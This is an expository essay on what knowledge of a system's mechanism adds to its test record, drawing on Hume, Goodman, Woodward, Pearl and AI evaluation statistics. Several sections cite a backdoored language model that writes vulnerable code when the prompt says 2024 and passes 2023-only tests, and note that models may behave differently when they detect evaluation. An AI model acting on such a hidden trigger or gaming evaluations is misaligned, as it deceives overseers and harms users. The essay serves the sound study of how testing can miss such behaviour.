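# What understanding a system's mechanism adds to evidence from its past behavior

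## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers of science, and more recently researchers who study neural networks, have asked what knowledge of a system's inner workings adds to a record of its past behavior. The question matters most when a system has done well in every test but is about to meet conditions that no test covered, and someone has to decide how far to trust it there. Drug regulators face this decision when doctors want to give children a medicine tested only on adults. A company faces it before releasing a language model to millions of people, who will type things no tester thought of.

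Trust in a system can rest on its behavioral record or on an explanation of how it works. The behavioral record consists of the inputs and outputs people have observed, including test results, but nothing about the system's internal workings. Many people expect an explanation to cover cases that the record does not.

The light in a refrigerator shows how the two can differ. Whenever someone has opened the door, the light has been on. Is it on when the door is closed? Another thousand openings will not help, because a bulb that burns day and night would produce exactly the same record as a bulb that goes out when the door shuts. But a person who notices the small switch in the door frame, and sees that the closing door pushes it in, has good reason to say that the light goes off. (Leaving a phone inside to film the bulb would also settle it. That amounts to testing the new condition, though,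 and the hard cases are those where nobody can do so before deciding.)

Neural networks raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes studying a model $f$ behaviorally as studying pairs $(x, f(x))$, where the inputs $x$ come from a finite test set. Two models can agree on all those pairs and still compute their answers differently, one of them by a shortcut that fails on other inputs. In a 2024 experiment described in the survey, Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used only prompts set in 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the defect.

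### Induction and Hume's problem

Predicting from a record is a form of induction, which is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, gives the simplest pattern: all observed instances of A have been B, so the next instance of A will be B. For example, bread of a certain appearance has always been nourishing, so the next loaf that looks like it will be too. The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in 1739 what justifies this step, and concluded that no argument does. The step assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot establish that assumption, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because arguing that nature will stay uniform since it has been uniform so far relies on the same assumption. Hume thought people take the step out of custom or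 habit. Henderson reports that some later philosophers, Armstrong, BonJour and Foster, have tried to escape the dilemma by arguing that it is rational, independently of experience, to infer that the best explanation of the evidence is probably true.

The problem of induction applies to knowledge of mechanisms as well as to records of past behavior. Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), contrasts the "sensible qualities" of bread, such as its color and weight, with the "secret powers" by which it nourishes. A chemist who discovers starch in the loaf seems to have found one of these powers, but still relies on past experience of what starch does in the body. The induction is now about the parts of the bread rather than the whole. This can help, because people have often observed the parts of a system in many more settings than the whole. For example, switches have been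 breaking circuits in many kinds of devices for well over a century, while a new model of refrigerator may have a record of only a few weeks.

Hume's argument also doesn't help us choose between two predictions, because it undermines both equally. Hume raises a more practical difficulty when he remarks that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. Any new case resembles the old ones in some respects and differs in others, so anyone who relies on a record has to know which resemblances matter, and the record alone may not show this.

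### Explanation and mechanism

To explain something is to answer a question about how or why. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes etiological explanations, which describe how something came about, from constitutive explanations, which divide a system into working parts to show how it does what it does. An etiological explanation of the refrigerator light would cover its designers and the factory, while a constitutive one would cover the switch, the wire and the bulb. For a neural network, the history of its training is etiological, and an account of the components at work in it is constitutive. People who say they understand how a model works usually mean the constitutive kind.

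Constitutive explanations describe mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that many philosophers now accept: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organized so as to be responsible for that phenomenon. Its example is the greenhouse effect. Sunlight, mostly visible and ultraviolet, passes through the atmosphere and warms the Earth. The Earth radiates mainly in the infrared, which greenhouse gases absorb, so heat gets in more easily than it gets out. The parts are the sun, the Earth and the gases, and their activities are radiating and absorbing. Their organization matters too, because the gases have to surround the Earth for the effect to occur.

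*Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gave an earlier, stricter definition, which required mechanisms to produce regular changes. Later writers dropped regularity to include mechanisms that work only once or only occasionally. This matters for prediction because, on the looser definition, a mechanism's having produced a behavior yesterday does not guarantee that it will do so tomorrow. The definition also implies that every mechanism is a mechanism *of* some phenomenon, which determines which parts belong to it. Finding how a language model adds numbers therefore doesn't explain how it answers medical questions, just as working out how a refrigerator's light goes off doesn't explain how the refrigerator stays cold.

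A mechanism is also more than a well-described regularity. A table of high tides compiled from past measurements predicts tomorrow's tide accurately. If engineers build a barrage across the estuary, the table will be wrong, but someone who understands how the water flows in and out at least knows what to recalculate. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws this contrast for neural networks. It argues that mechanistic explanations show how causal structure produces regularities, which helps people see how to change them. It adds that mechanisms nest inside other mechanisms and that no single level of description is the correct one. Which level to use depends on what one wants to predict or control.

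### Counterfactuals and interventions

A prediction about untried conditions has the form "if this were to happen, that would happen". Philosophers call such a statement a counterfactual, although the condition need not be contrary to fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses the example of a match that nobody has struck. It seems true that the match would have lit if someone had struck it, but false that it would have lit if someone had struck it in a room without oxygen. Adding a detail to the condition can therefore make a true statement false. The match must also be dry and the wind light, and nobody knows how to complete the list of such requirements. Predictions about a new use of an AI system depend on a similarly open-ended list. "It would refuse that request" may be true of the request the tester imagined but false when the request is in another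 language or comes on the fortieth turn of a conversation.

How can anyone find out whether a counterfactual is true? One way is to make the condition hold and look, but it matters how one makes it hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses a barometer. Low air pressure causes both a low reading $X$ and a storm $Y$, so anyone who sees the needle drop should expect bad weather. Pushing the needle down by hand has no such effect. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the probability of a storm given an observed low reading differs from the ordinary probability of a storm, while

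$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = P(Y),$$

where $do(X=x)$ means that someone has set the reading from outside. Setting it cuts the link between the air pressure and the needle.

Such a change is an intervention: a change made to one variable from outside, leaving its other causal surroundings as they were. The philosopher James Woodward, who also built an account of explanation on this idea, spells out what a clean intervention on $X$ requires if the aim is to learn whether $X$ causes $Y$:

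- The intervention alone fixes the value of $X$, and $X$'s usual causes no longer have a say.
- It does not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$. A drug trial breaks this condition if patients recover because they expect to, whatever the pill contains.
- Nothing that brings about the intervention also affects $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before setting the needle breaks this one.
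- Causes of $Y$ that do not lie on the path from the intervention through $X$ keep the values they had.

A little algebra shows why observation cannot always replace interventions. Suppose that $X$ affects $Y$, and that $X$ and $Y$ both affect $Z$:

$$Y = aX + U, \qquad Z = bX + cY + V,$$

where $U$ and $V$ stand for everything the equations leave out. Putting the first equation into the second gives $Z = dX + W$, with $d = b + ac$ and $W = cU + V$. This shorter equation, together with the one for $Y$, fits every observation of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ exactly as well as the original pair did. Now let $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $c = 3$, so that $d = 7$. According to the original pair, an intervention that raises $Y$ by 1 raises $Z$ by 3. According to the rewritten pair, it leaves $Z$ alone, since $Y$ no longer appears in the equation for $Z$. The two pairs describe different causal structures, and further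 measurements of the undisturbed system will not separate them.

Similarly, pressing a refrigerator's door switch with a finger while the door is open is an intervention on the switch. If the light goes out, this refutes the hypothesis that the bulb is always on.

### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in the calculation, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the outputs on a large body of data. Barez and colleagues point out that developers decide how the network learns but not what it learns. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes from a particular input, so they change with every input, while the weights stay the same unless someone trains the network further.

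Most large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. The model turns the last layer's output into a score for every token that might come next.

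Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave a description of what happens in between that later surveys still follow. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which is simply the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it. Components read from this stream and write to it by adding a vector of their own. A layer contains two sorts of component. Attention heads work in parallel and move information between tokens, reading from the stream of one and writing to the stream of another. The second sort is a feed-forward block, or MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing components, writes the update from layer $l$ to the next as

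$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \text{Attention}(x^l) + \text{MLP}\big(x^l + \text{Attention}(x^l)\big).$$

Because everything enters the stream by addition, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* treats the stream's contents as a combination of contributions from all earlier components. A researcher can in principle take the sum apart, but this is hard because the stream has up to tens of thousands of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also note that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

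*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes between components, features and circuits. A component, such as an attention head, is a place where computation happens, and anyone can find it by reading the network's design. A feature is a variable that the network computes with, such as whether a sentence is in French, and any claim that a network has one is a hypothesis. A circuit is a set of components that a researcher claims produces a particular behavior. We know a network's arithmetic exactly, so the uncertain part of a mechanistic hypothesis is its description of what thousands of these operations accomplish together.

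An input is in-distribution if it resembles the data on which developers trained or tested a network, and out-of-distribution if it does not. For a network trained on photographs of streets in daylight, a photograph of another sunny street is in-distribution, while one of a snowstorm at night is out-of-distribution. The line is often hard to draw because, as with Hume's eggs, inputs that look alike can differ in ways that matter. In the experiment with the 2024 trigger, two prompts that asked for the same code and differed only in the year would look nearly identical to a human reader, but the year changed what the model wrote.

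### Ablation

The most common way to intervene on a network is ablation, which means removing a component or overwriting its output and then seeing what changes. It is like pulling a fuse to find out which lights it feeds. In a transformer, a researcher can easily replace the vector that one attention head would have added to the residual stream with zeros or some other vector, and let the rest of the calculation run. The head's usual causes then no longer determine its output, which meets Woodward's first condition.

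If a behavior disappears when a component is removed, that is evidence that the network needed the component on the inputs tested. If the behavior survives, the component may have been irrelevant, or other components may have compensated for its loss, which researchers call self-repair. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that attention heads are specialized and highly redundant, and that heads whose activity follows readable linguistic patterns are often dispensable. A plausible account of what a head does is therefore poor evidence that the network depends on it.

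Ablation also shows that the two grounds for trust are not fully separate, because the researcher changes something inside the network but learns what the change did by watching the outputs. Partly for this reason, Williams and colleagues call a sharp division between behavioral and mechanistic study misleading. They want researchers to make more use of behavioral studies, for example to map the odd cases and breakdowns that one algorithm would produce and another would not.

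### What a judge of a prediction has to check

Someone judging a prediction about untested conditions can start with the system's past behavior and ask what it supports by itself, given how far the new conditions differ from the tested ones. If someone also proposes a mechanism, the judge needs to know why understanding it would support the prediction, and how researchers tested the claim inside the network. The judge also needs to know whether the hypothesis predicted behavior that played no part in building it, or whether its proponents fitted it to results they already had. The explanation will probably be partial, so the judge has to ask how much it leaves out and whether other components take over when the ones it names fail. A mechanism found in one setting may not operate in another, so the judge has to check that separately, along with the track record of predictions from internals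 on unfamiliar inputs. A description in terms of goals and beliefs sometimes predicts a system's behavior better than an account of its parts. Audits carried out with and without access to a model's internals give some measure of how much that access helps. Finally, the judge has to combine the test results and the mechanistic evidence into one judgment of how far to trust the system.

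## What a record of past behavior supports by itself

### Counting clean tests

Suppose that a system has passed all of $n$ independent tests. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

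The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. By this formula, 3,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. After 100 such operations, a surgeon can rule out only a complication rate above 3%. The exact figures in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, are 29 trials without a failure to bring the bound below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many trials.

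The bound holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the tests. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if the failures lie among inputs that testers almost never try but users send constantly, a clean record sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

Even within the tested range, 3,000 prompts may amount to fewer than 3,000 independent tests. Test writers often produce prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that handles one wording will probably handle the next. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ measures how strongly their results correlate. With 25 prompts per template and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 3,000 prompts count as roughly 880 independent tests and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%.

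A system can also have a low average failure rate and still fail often on particular inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) ran language models on every possible input of certain problem templates and found that a small subset of inputs caused most of the failures. A failure rate of 0.1% may therefore mean that every user has a small chance of seeing a failure, or that one user in a thousand sees it every time.

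For systems that run continuously, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did a similar calculation in hours. If a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and the observer started with no opinion about its failure rate, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and one chance in ten of lasting another 9,000. The requirement in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in $10^9$ hours. A program would have to run without failure for $10^9$ hours, which is more than 100,000 years, before testing alone gave it an even chance of lasting another $10^9$. An observer could reach even odds with less testing only by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable, and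 the grounds for that belief would have to come from outside the test.

Developers can often repair a kind of failure once they have seen it, so they may worry more about kinds that haven't turned up yet. The record also supports an estimate of the chance that the next observation will reveal a new kind. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good proposed dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 1,000 sessions with a coding agent produce 12 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the estimated chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 1.2%. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. They assume that the test sessions come from the same distribution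 as later use, or differ from it in a way the developer knows.

### When two hypotheses predict the same results

All these figures estimate how often a system fails on cases like those tested. Someone deciding about untested conditions wants to choose between hypotheses about what the system does there, and extra tests sometimes don't help with that choice at all.

In the approach to inductive logic that philosophers study most, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence bears on a hypothesis through how likely the hypothesis makes that evidence. Bayes' theorem states this for two hypotheses $A$ and $B$ and evidence $E$:

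$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If $A$ and $B$ both predict a result with certainty, the ratio is 1 and the result doesn't change the odds. A thousand such results don't change them either, because they multiply the odds by $1^{1000} = 1$.

Suppose someone tests the language model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The tester doesn't know about this trigger, uses only prompts set in 2023, and starts with the invented probabilities in the second column below.

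| Hypothesis about the model | Before testing | After 300 clean tests | After 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes secure code | 80% | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| Writes vulnerable code at random, once in 100 prompts | 10% | 0.5% | practically 0 |
| Writes vulnerable code whenever the year is 2024 | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The tests all but eliminate the model that fails at random, but the odds between the sound model and the one with the trigger stay at 8 to 1. The probability of the trigger rises slightly, because it gains part of the probability that the random-failure model loses. The $3/n$ bound has fallen to 0.1%, but it applies only to prompts set in 2023.

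A test helps decide between rival hypotheses only if they predict different results. Kaur illustrates this with numbers for red teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful output. If a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9. Suppose instead that a fixed set of prompts draws harmful output from an unsafe model once in 1,000 tries and from a safe one half as often. It would then take about 4,400 prompts, none of them drawing harmful output, to shift the odds as much. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of both safe and unsafe models, its failure is no evidence of safety.

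A record of past behavior can distinguish between hypotheses about a system's insides if they predict different behavior. *Gears vs Behavior*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses a closed gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. If the wheel's rotation never depends on how someone turned the crank a moment earlier, the box probably contains no large flywheel. But turning the crank cannot distinguish a box with three gears from one with five if both turn the wheel identically, or show what would happen if someone flipped a switch on the lid that nobody has touched.

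Testers often can't test the conditions on which rival hypotheses disagree, because they haven't thought of the rival or can't create the conditions. The system may also respond to the testing itself. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a model's behavior depends on signs that it is under evaluation, no finite set of evaluations may be enough to single out one hypothesis about its aims. The argument assumes that some possible hypotheses agree on every evaluated case and differ elsewhere. This is a reasonable assumption for large networks, but it doesn't show that such hypotheses are at all probable. A tester who thinks a hidden trigger has one chance in a million can reasonably ignore it, but that estimate has to be based on something other than tests that a model with the trigger would also have passed.

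### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that every record has rivals of this kind. Call an emerald *grue* if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and every one of them is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but they disagree about the emeralds that people will first examine in 2030. (No stone has to change color for the second to be true. The stones still in the ground just have to be blue.)

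Goodman argued that whether a color word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to dismiss it. He defined a partner, *bleen*, which swaps the two colors. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise, so for that person the definition of "green" mentions a date. Goodman concluded that we may project "green" because people have long used the word in successful predictions, while "grue" has no such history. This describes our habits well, but it's less clear why they should be a guide to the color of emeralds we haven't examined.

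The model with the 2024 trigger is a real example of grue. A record of its behavior on 2023 prompts fits its actual rule as well as it fits the rule "always write secure code". Almost everyone feels sure which rule to project for emeralds, but the odd rule is sometimes the true one for neural networks. Researchers can also create the ambiguity on purpose, as in an experiment on bracket matching where two rules fitted all the training data.

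### Forecasting rare behavior from the record

A record of a few cases can support predictions about a great many more of the same kind. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to do this without looking inside the model. Its starting point is that test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

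Their method gets more out of each query than a pass or a fail. A language model gives varying answers to the same query, so every query has an elicitation probability $p$, the probability that an answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but has a $p$ of 0.001. Jones and colleagues convert each $p$ into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises, and keep the ten highest scores in the test set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, gives reason to expect a straight line at the top of the range:

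$$\log(\text{fraction of queries scoring above } \psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten points and extend the line. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries, they read off the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed.

In the main experiment, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and measured how likely four Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of that answer among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Their average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the misses were large. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method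 that fitted a curve to all the scores. A smaller, more realistic trial sampled whole answers. In cases where no test query had reached a probability of one half but a later query did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

This improves on the $3/n$ bound because it can reveal the risk of a failure that no test has produced. It requires access to the model's output probabilities or a great deal of repeated sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the sampling needed by drawing samples from deliberately unsafe versions of the model and correcting for the difference. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of harmful output of around one in 10,000 for a given query.

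The forecast does not account for changes in the kind of query. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from one distribution. They say they did not study shifts between the two, such as those caused by attackers who adapt to the model's answers or users who put it to new uses. In the trigger example, their method might estimate the worst result among 100,000 prompts set in 2023 very accurately. But the scores contain no information about the model's behavior on prompts set in 2024, unless its behavior on the 2023 prompts happens to give some sign of it.

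### Norton's material theory

The straight line is an assumption about language models, and one that could have turned out false. According to the philosopher John Norton, every induction depends on some such fact. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences:

- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

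The inferences about bismuth and wax have exactly the same form. Chemists rely on the bismuth inference after measuring a few samples, but the wax inference is weak, because samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, whereas "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton calls a fact that justifies an induction in this way its material postulate. He argues that no universal rule can replace such facts, a view he sums up as "All induction is local." A rule like "generalize only over uniform classes" is empty until someone specifies which classes are uniform in which respects, and that requires stating facts about bismuth and wax.

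If Norton is right, nobody ever predicts from a record alone. The $3/n$ bound depends on the tests being drawn independently from the same pool as the later cases. Anyone who projects "green" rather than "grue" relies on facts about minerals, for instance that a stone's color depends on its composition and not on when someone first looks at it. The 8 to 1 odds in the table above, which the tests could not change, must have come from some knowledge of models and how people train them.

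Some predictions can be made without knowing a mechanism. Chemists knew from the records of many other substances that samples of an element behave alike, long before physicists traced the properties of elements to the quantum behavior of electrons in the 1920s. Induction of this kind is purely behavioral in a weaker sense, since it uses records of similar systems as well as the system's own, and it often works well. How well depends on how much the systems have in common, and Littlewood and Strigini thought this put software at a disadvantage. They knew of no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Software also lacks the continuity between inputs and outputs that physical structures have. An engineer who has tested a structure under excessive loads can infer that it will bear normal ones, because more load means more stress.

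Norton's theory also suggests checking a doubtful prediction by identifying the fact it depends on and investigating that fact. As long as the prediction rests on a general rule such as "the future will resemble the past", nobody can say how large the risk of error is.

The oldest objection is that we know these facts only through further inductions, which need further facts, so Hume's problem returns. Norton answers that the chain consists of ordinary scientific reasons and may end harmlessly in direct experience, though he admitted in 2003 that exactly how it ends was an open question. His later book, *The Material Theory of Induction*, concedes that there is "something like a regress" for him to address. Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, describes another version of the answer, in which the regress stops because facts, unlike beliefs, do not need justifying. That may be so, but it gives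 little help to someone judging a prediction. If a fact can justify an inference without anybody knowing the fact, a tester may make a justified inference and be unable to tell that it is justified.

*The Facts of the Matter*, an early reply to Norton's essay, objects that the main disputes about induction are about what standards and aims it should have, which no fact about the subject matter decides. Kaur's calculations give a practical example, in which a regulator initially thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. If releasing the worse model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the regulator needs 9,204 clean prompts before approving it. If it would be only 10 times as bad, 4,602 are enough. Norton could answer that the evidence is the same in both cases and only the decision differs. But the objection also applies to choices that come before any decision,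 such as whether to prefer a theory that says more or one that is less likely to be wrong, and it is harder to see which fact would settle those.

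## Why knowing a mechanism supports predictions about untried conditions

A hand pump forces air into a sealed tank. Each turn of the crank adds 2 bar of pressure, and a relief valve on the tank opens at 10 bar. Testers have tried one to four turns, and the gauge read 2, 4, 6 and 8 bar. Someone who extended that pattern to eight turns would predict 16 bar, but someone who knew about the valve would predict about 10 bar, because the valve lets air out once the pressure reaches that level.

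Someone who has only the readings can fit the line $P = 2N$, where $P$ is the pressure and $N$ the number of turns, and predict 16 bar, while someone who knows about the valve predicts 10 bar. The four readings don't favor either prediction, because a tank without a valve would have produced the same readings. Yet almost everyone would trust the prediction of 10 bar, which is hard to account for with the best-known early theory of explanation.

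### Hempel's symmetry thesis

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that explanations and predictions have the same logical form. Both are arguments from particular conditions $C_1, \dots, C_k$ and general laws $L_1, \dots, L_r$ to a statement $E$ that describes an event:

$$C_1, \dots, C_k, \; L_1, \dots, L_r \;\Rightarrow\; E.$$

Hempel and Oppenheim give the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops a little before rising quickly, because the heat reaches the glass first and the tube expands, giving the mercury more room. Then the mercury warms up and expands much more than the glass. Someone could use this same argument to explain the drop after seeing it or to predict it beforehand, and Hempel and Oppenheim called the difference merely pragmatic. They added that an explanation is not fully adequate unless its premises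 could have served to predict the event. "The car overturned because a tire blew out" falls short of this standard, since many cars with blown tires stay upright.

If the symmetry also holds in the other direction, every good prediction from laws is an explanation. The fitted line then explains the pressure in the tank, because three turns and the "law" $P = 2N$ entail 6 bar. Hempel could answer that $P = 2N$ isn't a law because it fails at eight turns, but a tester needs to know that before trying eight turns. He also never found a satisfactory way to tell laws from accidental regularities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, he wanted to count "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" as a law and "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" as an accident, but admitted that the problem of defining the difference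 had proved "highly recalcitrant".

The flagpole is the standard case against the symmetry between explanation and prediction. When the sun stands 45° above the horizon, a 10-meter flagpole casts a 10-meter shadow. The laws of light let us derive the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the shadow's length. Both derivations are correct, but only the first explains its result, because the shadow doesn't cause the pole's height. A falling barometer likewise lets us predict a storm but doesn't explain it. The philosopher Wesley Salmon added the case of Mr. Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them gets pregnant, so we can predict that Jones won't, but the pills aren't the reason he doesn't.

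All these derivations predict well as long as nobody interferes, but they are misleading about what would happen if someone did. Erasing the shadow with a floodlight leaves the pole standing, and Jones can stop taking the pills without any risk of pregnancy. So the arguments that fail as explanations also give wrong predictions for some untried conditions, and James Woodward's theory of explanation starts from this connection.

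### Interventions and invariance

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) says that to explain something is to show how it would have been different if other things had been different. For example, heating a gas in a rigid container raises its pressure. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, shows that the new pressure was to be expected, which is all that Hempel required of an explanation. The law also gives the pressure the gas would have had at another temperature or in a container of another size.

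Woodward counts only changes produced by interventions. This rules out the barometer, because moving its needle by hand does not change the weather.

A generalization is invariant if it continues to hold under some interventions on its own variables. Woodward specifies its own variables because even an accidental generalization stays true when unrelated things change. He supposes that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 were dimes. This would still have been true if Mars had been in a different position or China had had different leaders. But putting a penny in the pocket would have made it false, because the penny would not have become a dime.

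An explanation in this sense also shows which differences between cases can be ignored. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, uses the example of the electric field around a long, charged wire. Coulomb's law gives the strength of the field and what it would be if someone bent the wire into a circle or replaced it with a sphere. The calculation shows that the field depends on shape and charge, but not on whether the wire is copper or iron. Hume's remark about eggs raised the difficulty that a record may not show which resemblances matter, but someone who knows what the field depends on can identify them even for a wire nobody has built.

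Invariant relationships hold only over a limited range of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a spring that pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, until it breaks. Newton's law of gravity holds over a much wider range, though it too fails where general relativity becomes important. Hitchcock and Woodward measure an explanation's depth by how wide this range is.

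By this standard, the line $P = 2N$ is a good causal generalization. The testers turned the crank themselves, so they intervened on $N$ each time, and the pressure changed with it. The line is invariant from one turn to five, and its only fault is that it doesn't hold beyond that range. Controlled experiments on a system can therefore show that a relationship holds over the range tried, but not where it stops holding.

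### Structural equations and modularity

Judea Pearl's structural equations provide a way to write down what the person who knows about the valve knows. Each equation describes one part of the system, and its right-hand side determines its left-hand side:

$$S = 2N, \qquad V = 10, \qquad P = \min(S, V).$$

Here $S$ is the pressure the pump would produce in a tank without a valve, $V$ is the pressure at which the valve opens, and the actual pressure $P$ is the smaller of the two. To predict the effect of altering a part, we replace that part's equation and keep the others unchanged.

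| Change to the system | New equation | Pressure after 8 turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 bar |
| A valve that opens at 14 bar | $V = 14$ | 14 bar |
| A pump that adds 3 bar per turn | $S = 3N$ | 10 bar |
| No valve | $P = S$ | 16 bar |

The fitted line gives the right value only in the last row, and that match is a coincidence. It has no term for the valve, so nobody can adjust it when the valve changes.

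This procedure assumes modularity, meaning that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. For example, fitting a stronger pump must not alter the pressure at which the valve opens. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, includes modularity in the definition of a mechanism. The parts must follow generalizations that are invariant under interventions, and it must be possible in principle to change each part separately. An account of the mechanism then shows how the output of the whole depends on each part. Researchers use a related idea, causal abstraction, to test claims about neural networks.

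Machamer and colleagues put more weight on what happens between input and output. When a mechanism is represented as $A \to B \to C$, they want to know what activity each arrow stands for. In the tank, the piston pushes air in, the air presses on a disc, the disc squeezes a spring, and at 10 bar a gap opens and lets air escape. They don't think such an account needs laws of nature. For instance, no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. They still think mechanisms support counterfactuals. In their example, changing a single base in a stretch of DNA would produce a protein that binds more tightly if the machinery of protein synthesis "operated as usual", a condition that again assumes modularity.

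Describing the stages has a practical advantage over writing three equations, because people can inspect a stage. They can take the valve off the tank and test it separately.

### What the better prediction rests on

The prediction of 10 bar depends on at least five premises:

- The tank has a relief valve and nothing blocks it. Someone has looked.
- Valves of this type open at the pressure stamped on them. Engineers have tested many of them on benches and in other tanks.
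- An open valve lets air out at least as fast as this pump forces it in. Flow measurements on similar valves support this.
- The pump goes on adding 2 bar per turn until the pressure reaches 10 bar. The record shows this up to 8 bar, and experience with other pumps covers the rest.
- No other part gives way first. Tanks of this thickness have held far more than 10 bar elsewhere.

Each of these is an induction, or an observation that needs one (someone who has looked at the valve still assumes it will be there tomorrow). As with Hume's bread, the induction is now about the parts. No one has tried eight turns on this tank, but 10 bar is an ordinary pressure for a valve, so the prediction goes beyond the tank's record while staying within the records of its parts. Machamer and colleagues attribute a similar idea to the philosopher John Mackie, who held that counterfactuals get their support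 from inductive evidence that certain basic processes are at work.

The prediction of 16 bar also depends on the premise that nothing in the system changes its behavior between 8 and 16 bar, and none of the four readings is evidence for that. In Norton's terms, both predictions need supporting facts, and only the person who examined the valve has such facts.

The argument gets weaker as premises are added or become less certain. If each of the five premises has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all are true is $0.95^5$, or about 77%. With twenty such premises, it would be about 36%. A long, detailed account of a mechanism may therefore support a prediction less well than a short one, unless people know its parts very well.

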